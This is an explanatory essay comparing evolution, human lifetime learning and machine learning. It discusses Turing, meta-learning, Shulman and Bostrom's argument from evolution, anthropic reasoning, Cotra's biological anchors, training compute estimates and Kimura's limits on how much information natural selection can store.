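# Could engineered intelligence acquire knowledge much faster than evolution did?

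## What is being compared: evolution, a brain's lifetime learning and machine learning

Natural selection produced the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. Since about the time of the first electronic computers, people have asked whether engineers could build a comparable learner much sooner, and whether that machine would then acquire knowledge faster than people do. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) took up these questions while considering how a machine might pass for a person in a written conversation. He estimated that writing the program by hand would take about sixty workers fifty years. As a quicker method, he proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, seeing how well it learned, then changing it and trying again. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations,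 and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. But he expected his procedure to be faster. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages", he wrote, and an experimenter who used intelligence should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also would not have to wait for random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will cure it.

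Natural selection acts on inherited variation. Individuals in a population vary because each carries its own combination of its parents' genes and because copying errors, or mutations, occur. Genes that help individuals leave more offspring become more common in the next generation. Biologists call the variation blind, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. What an animal learns during its lifetime also doesn't get into its genes. If a bird learns that a certain berry is poisonous, her chicks hatch without that knowledge. An engineer can in principle get around both limits by changing a design on purpose and carrying over what the last attempt revealed. Later writers used this contrast to build a formal argument that human-level AI is within reach.

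### Outer loops, inner loops and three learners

Natural selection shapes brains, which then learn to recognise things such as tigers. Machine learning researchers describe a similar arrangement, in systems that learn how to learn (meta-learning), as two loops. The outer loop is the slow process that shapes a learner, and the inner loop is the learning that the resulting learner does. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, applies this distinction to biology, with evolution as the outer loop and an individual's learning as the inner loop. The outer loop gives the inner loop a prior, or inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions before it has seen any data. A gazelle can run shortly after birth because of its prior, while a robot that works out how to move its joints by trial and error relies on data.

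Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a popular algorithm, defines the inner and outer loops precisely. Let θ be the starting weights of a neural network (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), and let Lₜ be the network's error on task t. For each task, the inner loop takes one step from θ in the direction that reduces the error, with step size α, and arrives at new weights φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ). The outer loop looks for the θ that minimises the total error after that step, Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ). The best θ need not perform well on any of the tasks before the step, because only the error after it counts. Griffiths notes that such tuning makes sense only where the inner loop has a fixed amount of data, as it does for an animal with a short life.

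Learning loops can nest more than two deep. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) distinguishes three levels in nature. Over generations, evolution supplies very general structure, such as an intuitive grasp of physics. Over a lifetime, an individual learns how whole families of tasks work, such as finding one's way around a city. Within a single task, the individual adapts quickly, for instance when looking for a restaurant in a new town. Each level supplies priors that speed up learning at the level below. Wang describes an old experiment with monkeys that shows this happening within one lifetime. Every six trials, the experimenters presented two new objects, only one of which earned a reward, regardless of its position. The best strategy is to choose one at random on the first trial, then keep choosing it if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. The monkeys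 learned this strategy only after long training with many sets of objects. Their training was therefore an inner loop relative to evolution and an outer loop relative to each new pair.

*Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) points out that when selection gives animals a strong prior by building into the genome what they formerly had to learn, their lifetime learning becomes faster and more reliable, but also more constrained.

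The comparison involves three learners. The first is natural selection, if "learning" is defined broadly enough to include a population's adaptation to its surroundings. Its experience consists of births and deaths, and what it retains is stored in the genes. The second is a human brain over a single lifetime. It starts with an inherited prior and, by Griffiths's figure, has significantly less than a million hours of experience to learn from. At death it loses everything except what other people have acquired from it through imitation, teaching, speech or writing (cultural inheritance). The third is the trained machine, for which the engineers' search for a design is the outer loop and training on data is the inner loop.

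Training a neural network does not correspond exactly to a brain's lifetime learning. Deep neural networks, as Wang observes, typically start from random weights and have very weak priors, so their training has to supply much of what a baby inherits as well as what a child learns. Griffiths describes evolution as the equivalent of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model, usually on text, images or video made by people. On his account, machine learning solves in one step a problem that is split between evolution and learning in humans. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that a person talking without pause at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to produce that many words. This is far more language than a child hears in a few years, but the child starts with a brain already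 shaped by selection, and a fair count would have to include that somehow. It would also have to include the contribution of the people who wrote the machine's training text, who had evolved brains and a long culture behind them.

### Three claims and four meanings of "faster"

Someone who holds that engineered intelligence could outpace evolution may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Engineers can find a good design for a learner faster than natural selection did.
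2. The learner that they design can acquire knowledge faster than a human being.
3. It can do so without the knowledge that selection stored in human brains.

People often treat three claims as one: that engineers can find a good design faster than evolution did, that the resulting machine will learn faster than a person, and that it can do without the knowledge evolution supplied. None of these entails the next, and Turing kept them separate. He thought that an experimenter would find a good child machine more quickly than evolution had found the child. Yet he assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child, so he was not predicting a fast learner. He likened the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", but he only hoped that the mechanism would be slight enough to program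 easily. If the brain in fact starts with a good deal of knowledge, engineers have to work out that knowledge themselves or copy it from creatures that have it. If they copied it and the machine then learned faster than any person, that would strongly support the claim about learning speed, but it would be no evidence that a machine can do without selection's help.

"Faster" is also ambiguous, because speed can be measured against at least four different things. The most common in this debate is the number of examples. A learner's sample efficiency is how little experience it needs to reach a given level of performance. People do well on this measure, and Griffiths's explanation is that humans who needed thousands of examples to identify a tiger would not have survived among tigers. Another measure is the number of operations, which is the total computation a learner performs. A learner may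 need few examples but a lot of computation if it does a lot of processing on each one.

Learning speed can also be measured in calendar time. Turing noted that components of the machines of his day worked about a thousand times faster than the nerve cells they resembled. Machines can also gather experience in parallel and copy the results directly from one to another, which brains cannot do. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human players of the board game Go, had several human lifetimes of simulated play. It learned more slowly per game than the man it beat, but much faster per year.

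The last measure is how many examples, operations or lives a learner uses for each bit it retains, where a bit is the information that halves the number of remaining possibilities. Natural selection uses whole organisms, and its gains last as long as selection maintains them. A brain uses far fewer resources to take in each bit but keeps it only for a lifetime. These measures can rank the same two learners in opposite orders, so calling one of them "faster" has no definite meaning until someone names the measure.

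### Evolved structure as knowledge

An older tradition treats what natural selection produces as a kind of knowledge. Its classic text, Konrad Lorenz's *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), starts from Immanuel Kant's view that space, time and causality are forms the mind brings to experience, not things we learn from it, and that we could have no experience without them. Lorenz, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, agreed that every individual has these forms beforehand, and argued that they came from adaptation. They fit the world for the same reasons that a horse's hoof fits the steppe before the horse is born and a fish's fin fits the water before the fish hatches. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes such inborn dispositions as "ontogenetically a priori and phylogenetically a posteriori",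 meaning that the individual has them before any experience and the species acquired them as it evolved.

Lorenz's a priori is a prior in the sense defined above, and natural selection is the outer loop that produced it. Wang gives the example of place cells, which are neurons that tend to fire only when an animal is in one particular place. The propensity to form these cells is innate, but the content of the map for any given environment is learned. An animal with this equipment still has to learn where the water is, but not that keeping track of places is worthwhile. The small size of the genome limits how much equipment of this kind animals can inherit (the genomic bottleneck).

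The psychologist Donald Campbell, who introduced the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974, went further than Lorenz. He thought that every gain in knowledge, from the wanderings of bacteria to science, comes from blind variation and selective retention. Many later mechanisms are shortcuts. Vision, for instance, lets an animal explore its surroundings without bumping into them. Campbell called such shortcuts vicarious selectors because they stand in for selection by the environment. Principia Cybernetica Web, a site on cybernetics and the theory of evolution, explains that once memory holds knowledge that fits, new trials no longer need to be blind, because the organism can first compare them with what it already knows.

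Campbell's view is awkward for both sides. It explains the speed of evolved brains, but it also allows an engineer's foresight to replace much blind trial and error, as Turing expected. Campbell would add that this foresight is itself a product of earlier selection.

The claim that all knowledge must come from selection may be true simply by definition, in which case no observation could count against it. *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theory, discusses this objection. Campbell himself, in an article published after his death, stopped calling every adaptation knowledge and kept the word for the vicarious selectors. That usage seems better, because only structures that help an animal learn, such as a horse's eye but not its hoof, could give a brain an advantage over a machine as a learner. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts,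 criticized the habit of treating almost every feature of an organism as a direct product of selection. If they are right, some of the brain's structure may carry no information about the world. Lorenz insisted that even the genuine adaptations are "only working hypotheses", good enough to keep a species alive but apt to fail in areas like atomic physics, which our ancestors never had to cope with. A designer who wanted a machine for such areas might do better with other priors.

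### A hidden string of 20 bits

To put numbers on the dispute, suppose someone has written down a string of 20 digits, each a zero or a one, and a learner has to find it by guessing. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strings, so knowing the right one means having 20 bits of information.

Suppose a learner has to guess a 20-bit string and is told only whether each guess is right or wrong. If it never repeats a guess, it will need about half a million guesses on average, because the right string is equally likely to turn up at any point. The first failure rules out one string in about a million, which gives the learner about a millionth of a bit of information. Now suppose the learner is told how many bits are correct. It can start with any guess, then flip one bit at a time, keeping the flip if the count goes up and undoing it if the count goes down. It needs at most 21 guesses, the first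 one plus one for each of the 20 bits.

If the learner again gets only a pass-or-fail reply but is told 15 of the 20 bits beforehand, 2⁵ = 32 candidates remain, and it finds the right one after 16 or 17 guesses on average. An onlooker who saw only the guessing would judge it some 30,000 times faster than the learner without the head start, and might credit a better method, although the method is the same. Lorenz, Campbell and others in their tradition warn against this mistake when people marvel at how little a child needs to see. The people who call selection wasteful are thinking of another real gap, the one between half a million guesses and 21. The head start is also risky, because if even one of the 15 bits is wrong, the string is not among the 32 candidates, and a learner that never questions its prior will never find it.

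Actual feedback lies somewhere between these cases. Turing pointed out that if a pupil is taught only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted other channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give instructions. Animals also receive information through their senses. *Learning and evolution* describes this flow of information as huge and continuous throughout life, though the information indicates only very indirectly how well the individual is doing.

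Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, used simulated evolution to search for the solution to nearly the same puzzle. Each organism had 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one setting of all 20 brought any extra offspring. Each connection had its own gene, which could fix the connection as present, fix it as absent, or leave it open as a switch. During its life, an organism tried random settings of its open switches and kept the good combination if it found it. An organism with 15 genes right and five switches open had one chance in 32 on each trial. The population solved the puzzle only when organisms could learn, and it then took far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, even though none passed on what it had learned. Genes that left the right connections open spread, and correct settings gradually replaced many of the open switches.

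The saving is in the number of organisms. Each organism ran many learning trials, and counting every trial would make the gain look smaller, though Hinton and Nowlan reply that a trial takes far less time and energy than producing a new organism. They also chose a puzzle that is extremely hard for selection, with no credit for coming close. They concede that biologists who believe natural problems already reward partial success have little reason to care about the effect. The fact that evolution works at all is a good reason to believe that partial success is rewarded, but, as Hinton and Nowlan add, it doesn't show whether those rewards would still exist if animals could not learn.

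## What evolution's success and its computing cost imply for engineers

Some writers argue that if evolution, a process without foresight, could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too, and sooner. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He treated evolution and engineering as two searches through a great many possible designs, and concluded that whatever has evolved can't be impossibly hard for engineers to design. He compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and people outdid the birds within a few decades of their first successes.

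Moravec also had a reason to think the search is manageable. The number of ways to combine parts grows exponentially with the number of parts, so nobody could find a complex design in one go. But if a searcher first finds good small parts and then combines those into larger ones, the number of attempts grows exponentially only within each stage, and the total is the sum across stages. In the puzzle of the hidden 20-bit string, a learner who gets a pass-or-fail reply on each block of five bits needs at most 4 × 2⁵ = 128 guesses, against 2²⁰ for the whole string at once. Evolution worked through such stages, from amino acids to cells to animals, so at least one staged route to a mind exists. This doesn't show that engineers can find that route or another.

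Moravec thought engineers lacked computing power. He calculated that the standard research computer of the day was about a million times too slow to match human vision, and thought that ten years of progress in electronics could close the gap. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote. An early reader disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). This critic saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, and suspected that existing computers could do it if programmed well enough. The evolutionary argument can't show which of them was right, because evolution had both a working design and a great deal of hardware to test it on.

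The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out in premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and reasons as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something stops us from using our abilities, there will be AI before long.

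"Before long" means within centuries, and the things that might stop us include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Turing expected an experimenter to outpace natural selection because people can use intelligence in their search, and Chalmers supports the second premise with the same reason. An opponent could reply that evolution needed either an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers answers by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so someone who believes in extraordinary luck must reject the first. This clarifies the argument but leaves open whether we were in fact lucky, and Chalmers claims only to have made a case that holds until someone rebuts it.

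### Two arguments that share a premise

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, separate two arguments that Moravec's and Chalmers's versions combine. The first, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, is that evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it is "non-hard" for evolution and therefore not extremely difficult for engineers, who will probably do it before too long. This argument does not specify what method the engineers would use.

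The other is the argument from evolutionary algorithms, programs that imitate natural selection by copying, varying and selecting candidate designs. It starts from the same two premises, plus a third, that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that produced us. If so, engineers can let intelligence evolve again without having to understand it.

Facts about evolution alone can't justify the first argument's step from evolution to engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that to accept this step, one must already believe that human problem-solving is powerful, or that AI researchers will keep finding clever methods. Someone who believes this strongly enough doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect clever engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. The argument therefore matters only to people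 who are moderately optimistic about engineers.

Engineers do better than evolution in many cases. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution and fairly easy for a modern civilisation. He concludes that evolution's success sets an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, and that the difficulty for people should be well below it, though by an amount that may vary with the problem. But evolution produced living cells more than three billion years ago, and nobody has yet designed one from scratch. The bound is also measured in huge populations and geological time. It implies that a finite amount of search is enough, but to conclude that they can do that search, engineers need either a comparable amount of computing or a more efficient way to search. How much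 more efficient a directed search can be is a matter for theory and experiment.

### Whether Earth was lucky

Both arguments assume that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom show that the existence of humans may not be evidence for this assumption at all. They describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop such brains. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops human-level brains. In both scenarios, all observers find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, because the planets where it failed to do so have no observers. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

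Bats and dolphins have sonar, and Shulman thinks it is sensible to infer that sonar is not ridiculously hard to evolve, since otherwise we would not expect to see it. But the same inference about intelligence is suspect, because intelligent creatures would see intelligence on their planet however hard it was to evolve.

How much this damages the argument depends on what people should conclude from the fact that they exist, which is an unsettled question in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading answers with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

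According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all the people created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin fell heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, and if it fell tails, the chance was only one in a hundred. So once you see that you are in one of those rooms, heads is a hundred times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. Before you see the number, you should consider tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the number then raises the odds of heads by a factor of a hundred, which makes heads and tails equally likely.

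With SSA, and evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, under both scenarios you are certain to find yourself on a planet where intelligence evolved, so that observation doesn't favour either one. SIA multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that scenario leads to that many times more planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars on Non-hard Intelligence to win a cent.

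That is a strong conclusion to draw from almost no data, and they acknowledge that some people will find it objectionable. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it. It is safer to ask what we can learn without SIA, from facts about evolution that observers were not bound to find.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, is one such fact. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus, after many failed attempts to get at a lobster in a corked fishbowl, pulled out the cork and ate the lobster. Birds also evolved advanced learning separately, using brain regions that mammals don't have. A crow named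 Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. We could have existed on a planet without clever octopuses or crows, so their presence is evidence that evolving that much intelligence from a worm was not extremely unlikely.

It leaves two points at which evolution may have been lucky. The step from a crow's or a chimpanzee's abilities to ours may be the hard one, since no other living species has made it. Or the worm may have been exceptional, passing on to all these animals not only neurons but perhaps some obscure feature that lets a nervous system grow into a large and capable brain. The second case would be much better for engineers, because they could study that feature in any living brain, though they would then be relying on something evolution had already found.

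### Clues from the timing

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took a few billion years to appear on Earth, which is close to the total time the planet can support life. He saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If the typical time were much shorter, we would expect intelligence to have appeared early on Earth. Since it didn't, the typical time is probably much longer, and Earth is probably one of the few planets where intelligence evolved while the planet was still habitable.

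But the same reasoning limits the number of unlikely steps involved. A step is hard if it would take longer on average than the habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps, one after another, within time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the fraction that have succeeded by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so t/T is roughly 0.8. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have succeeded as early as Earth did. With seven, the fraction is about a fifth, in line with the 21% that the economist Robin Hanson calculated, and with 20 it is about one in 80. Hundreds of hard steps are practically ruled out. In this model, hard steps are also roughly evenly spaced in time, so more than one is unlikely to fall within the six million years since our ancestors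 split from those of chimpanzees.

This helps engineers, who would rather have a few difficult inventions to make than hundreds, but it doesn't show how difficult those few are. Hanson compares the steps to locks that a burglar has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Among burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours will have taken about as long as one that normally takes one hour, because any burglar who needed longer ran out of time. A single step could still be so unlikely that only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ gets past it.

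A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[Link] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* objected that the model ignores destructive events such as mass extinctions, which can undo a step and have happened several times in the history of life. Shulman and Bostrom accept that the model would then count too few hard steps, but they expect the error to be modest, since planets where intelligence evolves will tend to have had unusually long gaps between disasters. They also admit that timing can't reveal dead ends, such as a poor type of nervous system that arises quickly on most planets and keeps better ones from getting started.

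Overall, they conclude that SIA strongly supports the premise, while SSA gives mixed evidence and perhaps moderate support. Engineers are in a somewhat better position than this suggests, because they already have computers and don't need to reinvent cells or sex, or repeat the luck that went into early life.

### The price of replaying evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also requires an estimate of how much computing it would take to repeat the relevant part of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom start with nervous systems because they think whatever evolved earlier is of little use to an AI designer. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is a generous assumption, insects would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. They then suppose that someone wants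 to simulate this many neurons through a billion years of evolution and finish within one year.

The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second). A realistic model of the neuron's electrical activity needs 1.2 million, and a more detailed one that divides the cell into compartments needs 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Models that treat whole groups of neurons together could need only 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron. From these inputs, Shulman and Bostrom give a total of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS.

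The top of that range is right, but the bottom appears to be a thousand times too low. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year multiplies the rate by 10⁹. At one FLOPS per neuron, the lowest estimate, the requirement is 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴ FLOPS, not the 10³¹ they state. For the most detailed simulation, it is 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁴. The error affects their comparison with the fastest supercomputer of the time, which managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS. They say that even a century of progress at the recent pace, one power of ten every 6.7 years, would not close the gap. A century at that pace gives almost exactly 15 powers of ten, which is the full gap between 10¹⁶ and 10³¹. Reaching 10³⁴ would take 18 powers of ten, or about 120 years, so the corrected figure supports their claim better than their own does.

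These figures are rates, so they must be converted to totals before they can be compared with the size of a training run. Running at 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS for one year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, takes about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The total would be the same if the replay took ten years on machines a tenth as fast.

Nobody would need to pay the full price, since natural selection was a wasteful way to get intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom name several kinds of waste:

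- Selection was not aimed at intelligence. A cleverer animal may lose out because its brain uses more energy or takes longer to mature, and where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to pay off.
- Much selection went into unrelated matters, such as the endless arms race between immune systems and parasites.
- Mutations that have reliably killed their carriers keep turning up, and evolution makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
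- Populations get stuck in local optima, where every small change is for the worse although a much better design exists further off. An engineer might notice this and change the search, or set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.

An engineer running an evolutionary algorithm could avoid most of this fairly easily. But Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much computing that would save. They write that "for aught we know" it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). That range is too wide to show whether the totals above could be brought within reach. Saving 25 powers of ten from the low estimate leaves 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the supercomputer of 2012 could have done in three seconds. Nobody has evolved a human-level mind with so little computing, so that combination must be wrong. Saving only five from the high estimate leaves 3 × 10⁴⁶, which is far out of reach. Shulman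 and Bostrom doubt that the savings are large enough for this version of the argument to succeed.

Evolving intelligence on a computer could also take more computation than they calculate, because natural evolution needed none to produce its environment. Weather, prey, predators and the animals' own bodies all simply followed physics. If evolving intelligence took a physically exact world, no computer could simulate one, and using robots in the real world instead might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think that such realism is probably unnecessary, and that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but like the argument from problem difficulty, it depends on a judgment about what engineers can do.

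### Cotra's anchors and actual training runs

The best-known use of such numbers is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report forecasting when AI would transform the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She used several "biological anchors", which are guesses, based on facts about living things, at the computation needed to train such a system. Two of them correspond to the outer and inner loops.

Cotra's lifetime anchor, about 10²⁴ FLOP, covers what one brain does while it grows up. A common but very uncertain estimate is that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes to 10²⁴ over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The evolution anchor covers all animals with neurons, from the earliest to modern humans, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, gives it as 10⁴¹ FLOP. Spread over a billion years, or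 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations per second for all the nervous systems alive at any one time. Shulman and Bostrom's neurons, at one FLOPS each, come to 10²⁵, so the two estimates agree to within a factor of about three if one corrects the low end of the 2012 range. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, since both estimates depend on a neuron model that needs very little computation, but it suggests that 10⁴¹ is the right figure for Cotra's anchor and not the 10⁴⁵ that some later accounts give.

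Actual training runs fall between the two anchors. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took somewhat more than 10²³ FLOP. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and later runs may well be larger.

| What is counted | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human brain over thirty years | 10²⁴ |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Ten million human brains over a million years | 3 × 10³⁵ |
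| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom's replay, corrected | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Grok 4 thus used about 500 times the computation of a human upbringing and about one part in 200 trillion of the evolution anchor. But a single run is only an inner loop, and the engineers' outer loop includes all the experiments that led up to it. Even if those experiments took a thousand times as much computation as the final run, the total would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The thinking of a hundred thousand researchers, at 10²⁴ FLOP each, would add another 10²⁹. The sum is still less than a hundred-billionth of the anchor.

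Engineers have used far less computation than evolution did, yet by early 2026 they had built systems that could do tasks that take people hours (Alexander 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*). Getting this far therefore does not require repeating evolution's computation. But that computation may still have been necessary, since people with evolved brains wrote most of the text that these systems learn from.

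### Objections and retrospectives

Critics have called the evolution anchor both too low and too high. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that it omits the computation the environment would require. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate that amount but made little progress, so they estimated an upper limit from energy instead. Animals can't compute more than the sunlight reaching Earth will power. The limit is 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP if one converts energy into computation at the rate of a human brain, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the rate of a whole human body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. But this limit depends on how much of the energy one assumes went to other uses. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and brains that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts could perform about 3 × 10⁴⁷ operations on a billion years of that power. To get down to 10⁴⁰, one has to assume that nearly all of the energy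 went elsewhere, which is surely true.

Another objection, from the 2026 reply *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, is that more than 90% of the evolution anchor is the nervous activity of nematodes, which are tiny worms, and that this has no bearing on how humans evolved. This is a good objection to treating 10⁴¹ operations as the computation needed to produce human intelligence, because selection among modern nematodes did not test any variant that led to us. A count restricted to our own ancestors would be much lower. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture below ten million, and ten million brains at 10¹⁵ operations per second perform about 3 × 10³⁵ operations in a million years. If engineers could start from something like an ape's brain, that figure would be a better guide to the computation still needed, and it is still almost a billion times the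 computation used to train Grok 4.

The lifetime anchor also has problems. Cotra estimated that machine learning in 2020 was about 300 times (2.5 orders of magnitude) less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons have little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If one applies the factor of 300 to the lifetime anchor anyway, the requirement is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4 has already passed.

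Cotra's forecast was too late, by most current estimates. Her best guess was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050, according to *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, with 2040 and 2090 as her aggressive and conservative alternatives. Alexander attributes the error mainly to her assumption that better algorithms would make each unit of computation go about 30% further every year. She based that figure largely on image-recognition programs and admitted she had studied it little. A 2025 review by John Crox, using data from the research group Epoch AI, put the actual improvement at 200% a year, a tripling. Physical computation also grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective computation, which combines the two, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth the forecast had assumed.

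Alexander considers this a partial vindication, because correcting the wrong inputs would have produced a good forecast. He adds that the evolution anchor hardly mattered, since the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out. The 2026 reply rejects that defence, arguing that nobody would trust an economist's forecast of moderate growth if it depended on balancing a paradise at one extreme against an alien visit at the other. The reply has the stronger argument about the evolution anchor, because a forecast that stays the same when the anchor is removed can't provide evidence that the anchor was right.

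The corrected growth rate is more informative about evolution than the forecast was, because it measures how quickly engineers are finding the kind of savings that Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate. At a threefold gain each year, reducing the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ would take between ten and eleven years, 10¹⁰ about 21, and 10²⁵ more than fifty. These gains are improvements on engineers' own methods, not on natural selection, and they may not continue. Without them, a training run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP around 2051 if physical computation kept growing 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4's level. Part of that growth has come from companies' rising spending, which can't outgrow the world economy for long.

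## How much information natural selection can store per generation

If evolved structure explains why humans learn so quickly, natural selection must have stored a useful amount of information in the genes. That amount is how much engineers have to match. We can't tell from the amount alone how hard the information would be to rediscover, since guessing with only pass-or-fail feedback would never find even a 200-bit string. Geneticists have been trying to calculate how much selection can store since about 1960, and their estimates of the maximum rate range from less than one bit per generation to thousands.

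The simplest limit comes from counting survivors. In a population of constant size, each couple leaves two surviving children on average, so if couples have 16 children, selection can pick one in every eight. Suppose the population starts with eight equally common variants of a gene, and every survivor carries the best one. Selection has then reduced eight possibilities to one, which stores log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Starting with a rarer variant doesn't raise this limit, because even if all its carriers' children survive, it becomes only eight times as common in one generation. A variant that starts in one individual out of 2²⁰ needs at least seven generations to take over, however useful it is. If couples have four children, the limit is one bit per generation. The actual rate should be lower, because many animals die for reasons unrelated to their genes.

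### Kimura's and Worden's limits

The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured the information in a set of genes by how unlikely chance alone would be to produce it. A set that chance would produce once in 2²⁰ tries holds 20 bits. He found that selection accumulates information at a rate proportional to the substitutional load, which is the fitness a population loses while a better variant of a gene replaces an older one. If Lₑ is the load per generation on a logarithmic scale, the rate is Lₑ/ln 2, or about 1.44 Lₑ bits per generation. A simple case without sex shows why. If a variant starts at frequency p, the total load while it replaces the older one is ln(1/p), and the information gained is log₂(1/p) bits, which equals the load divided by ln 2. When only an eighth of the young survive, the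 load is ln 8 and the formula gives 3 bits, as before.

Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, put the load at 0.199. At that load, selection removes about 18% of each generation and adds about 0.29 bits of information per generation. He estimated that animals had accumulated around 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began, which implies roughly one generation a year. Kimura derived the load rather than measuring it. He relied on a hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates and gene dominance to minimize the total load, and on an assumed pace of one gene replacement every 300 generations. The same calculation gave a mutation rate close to the one observed in fruit flies, which is some support for it, though not for applying it to mammals.

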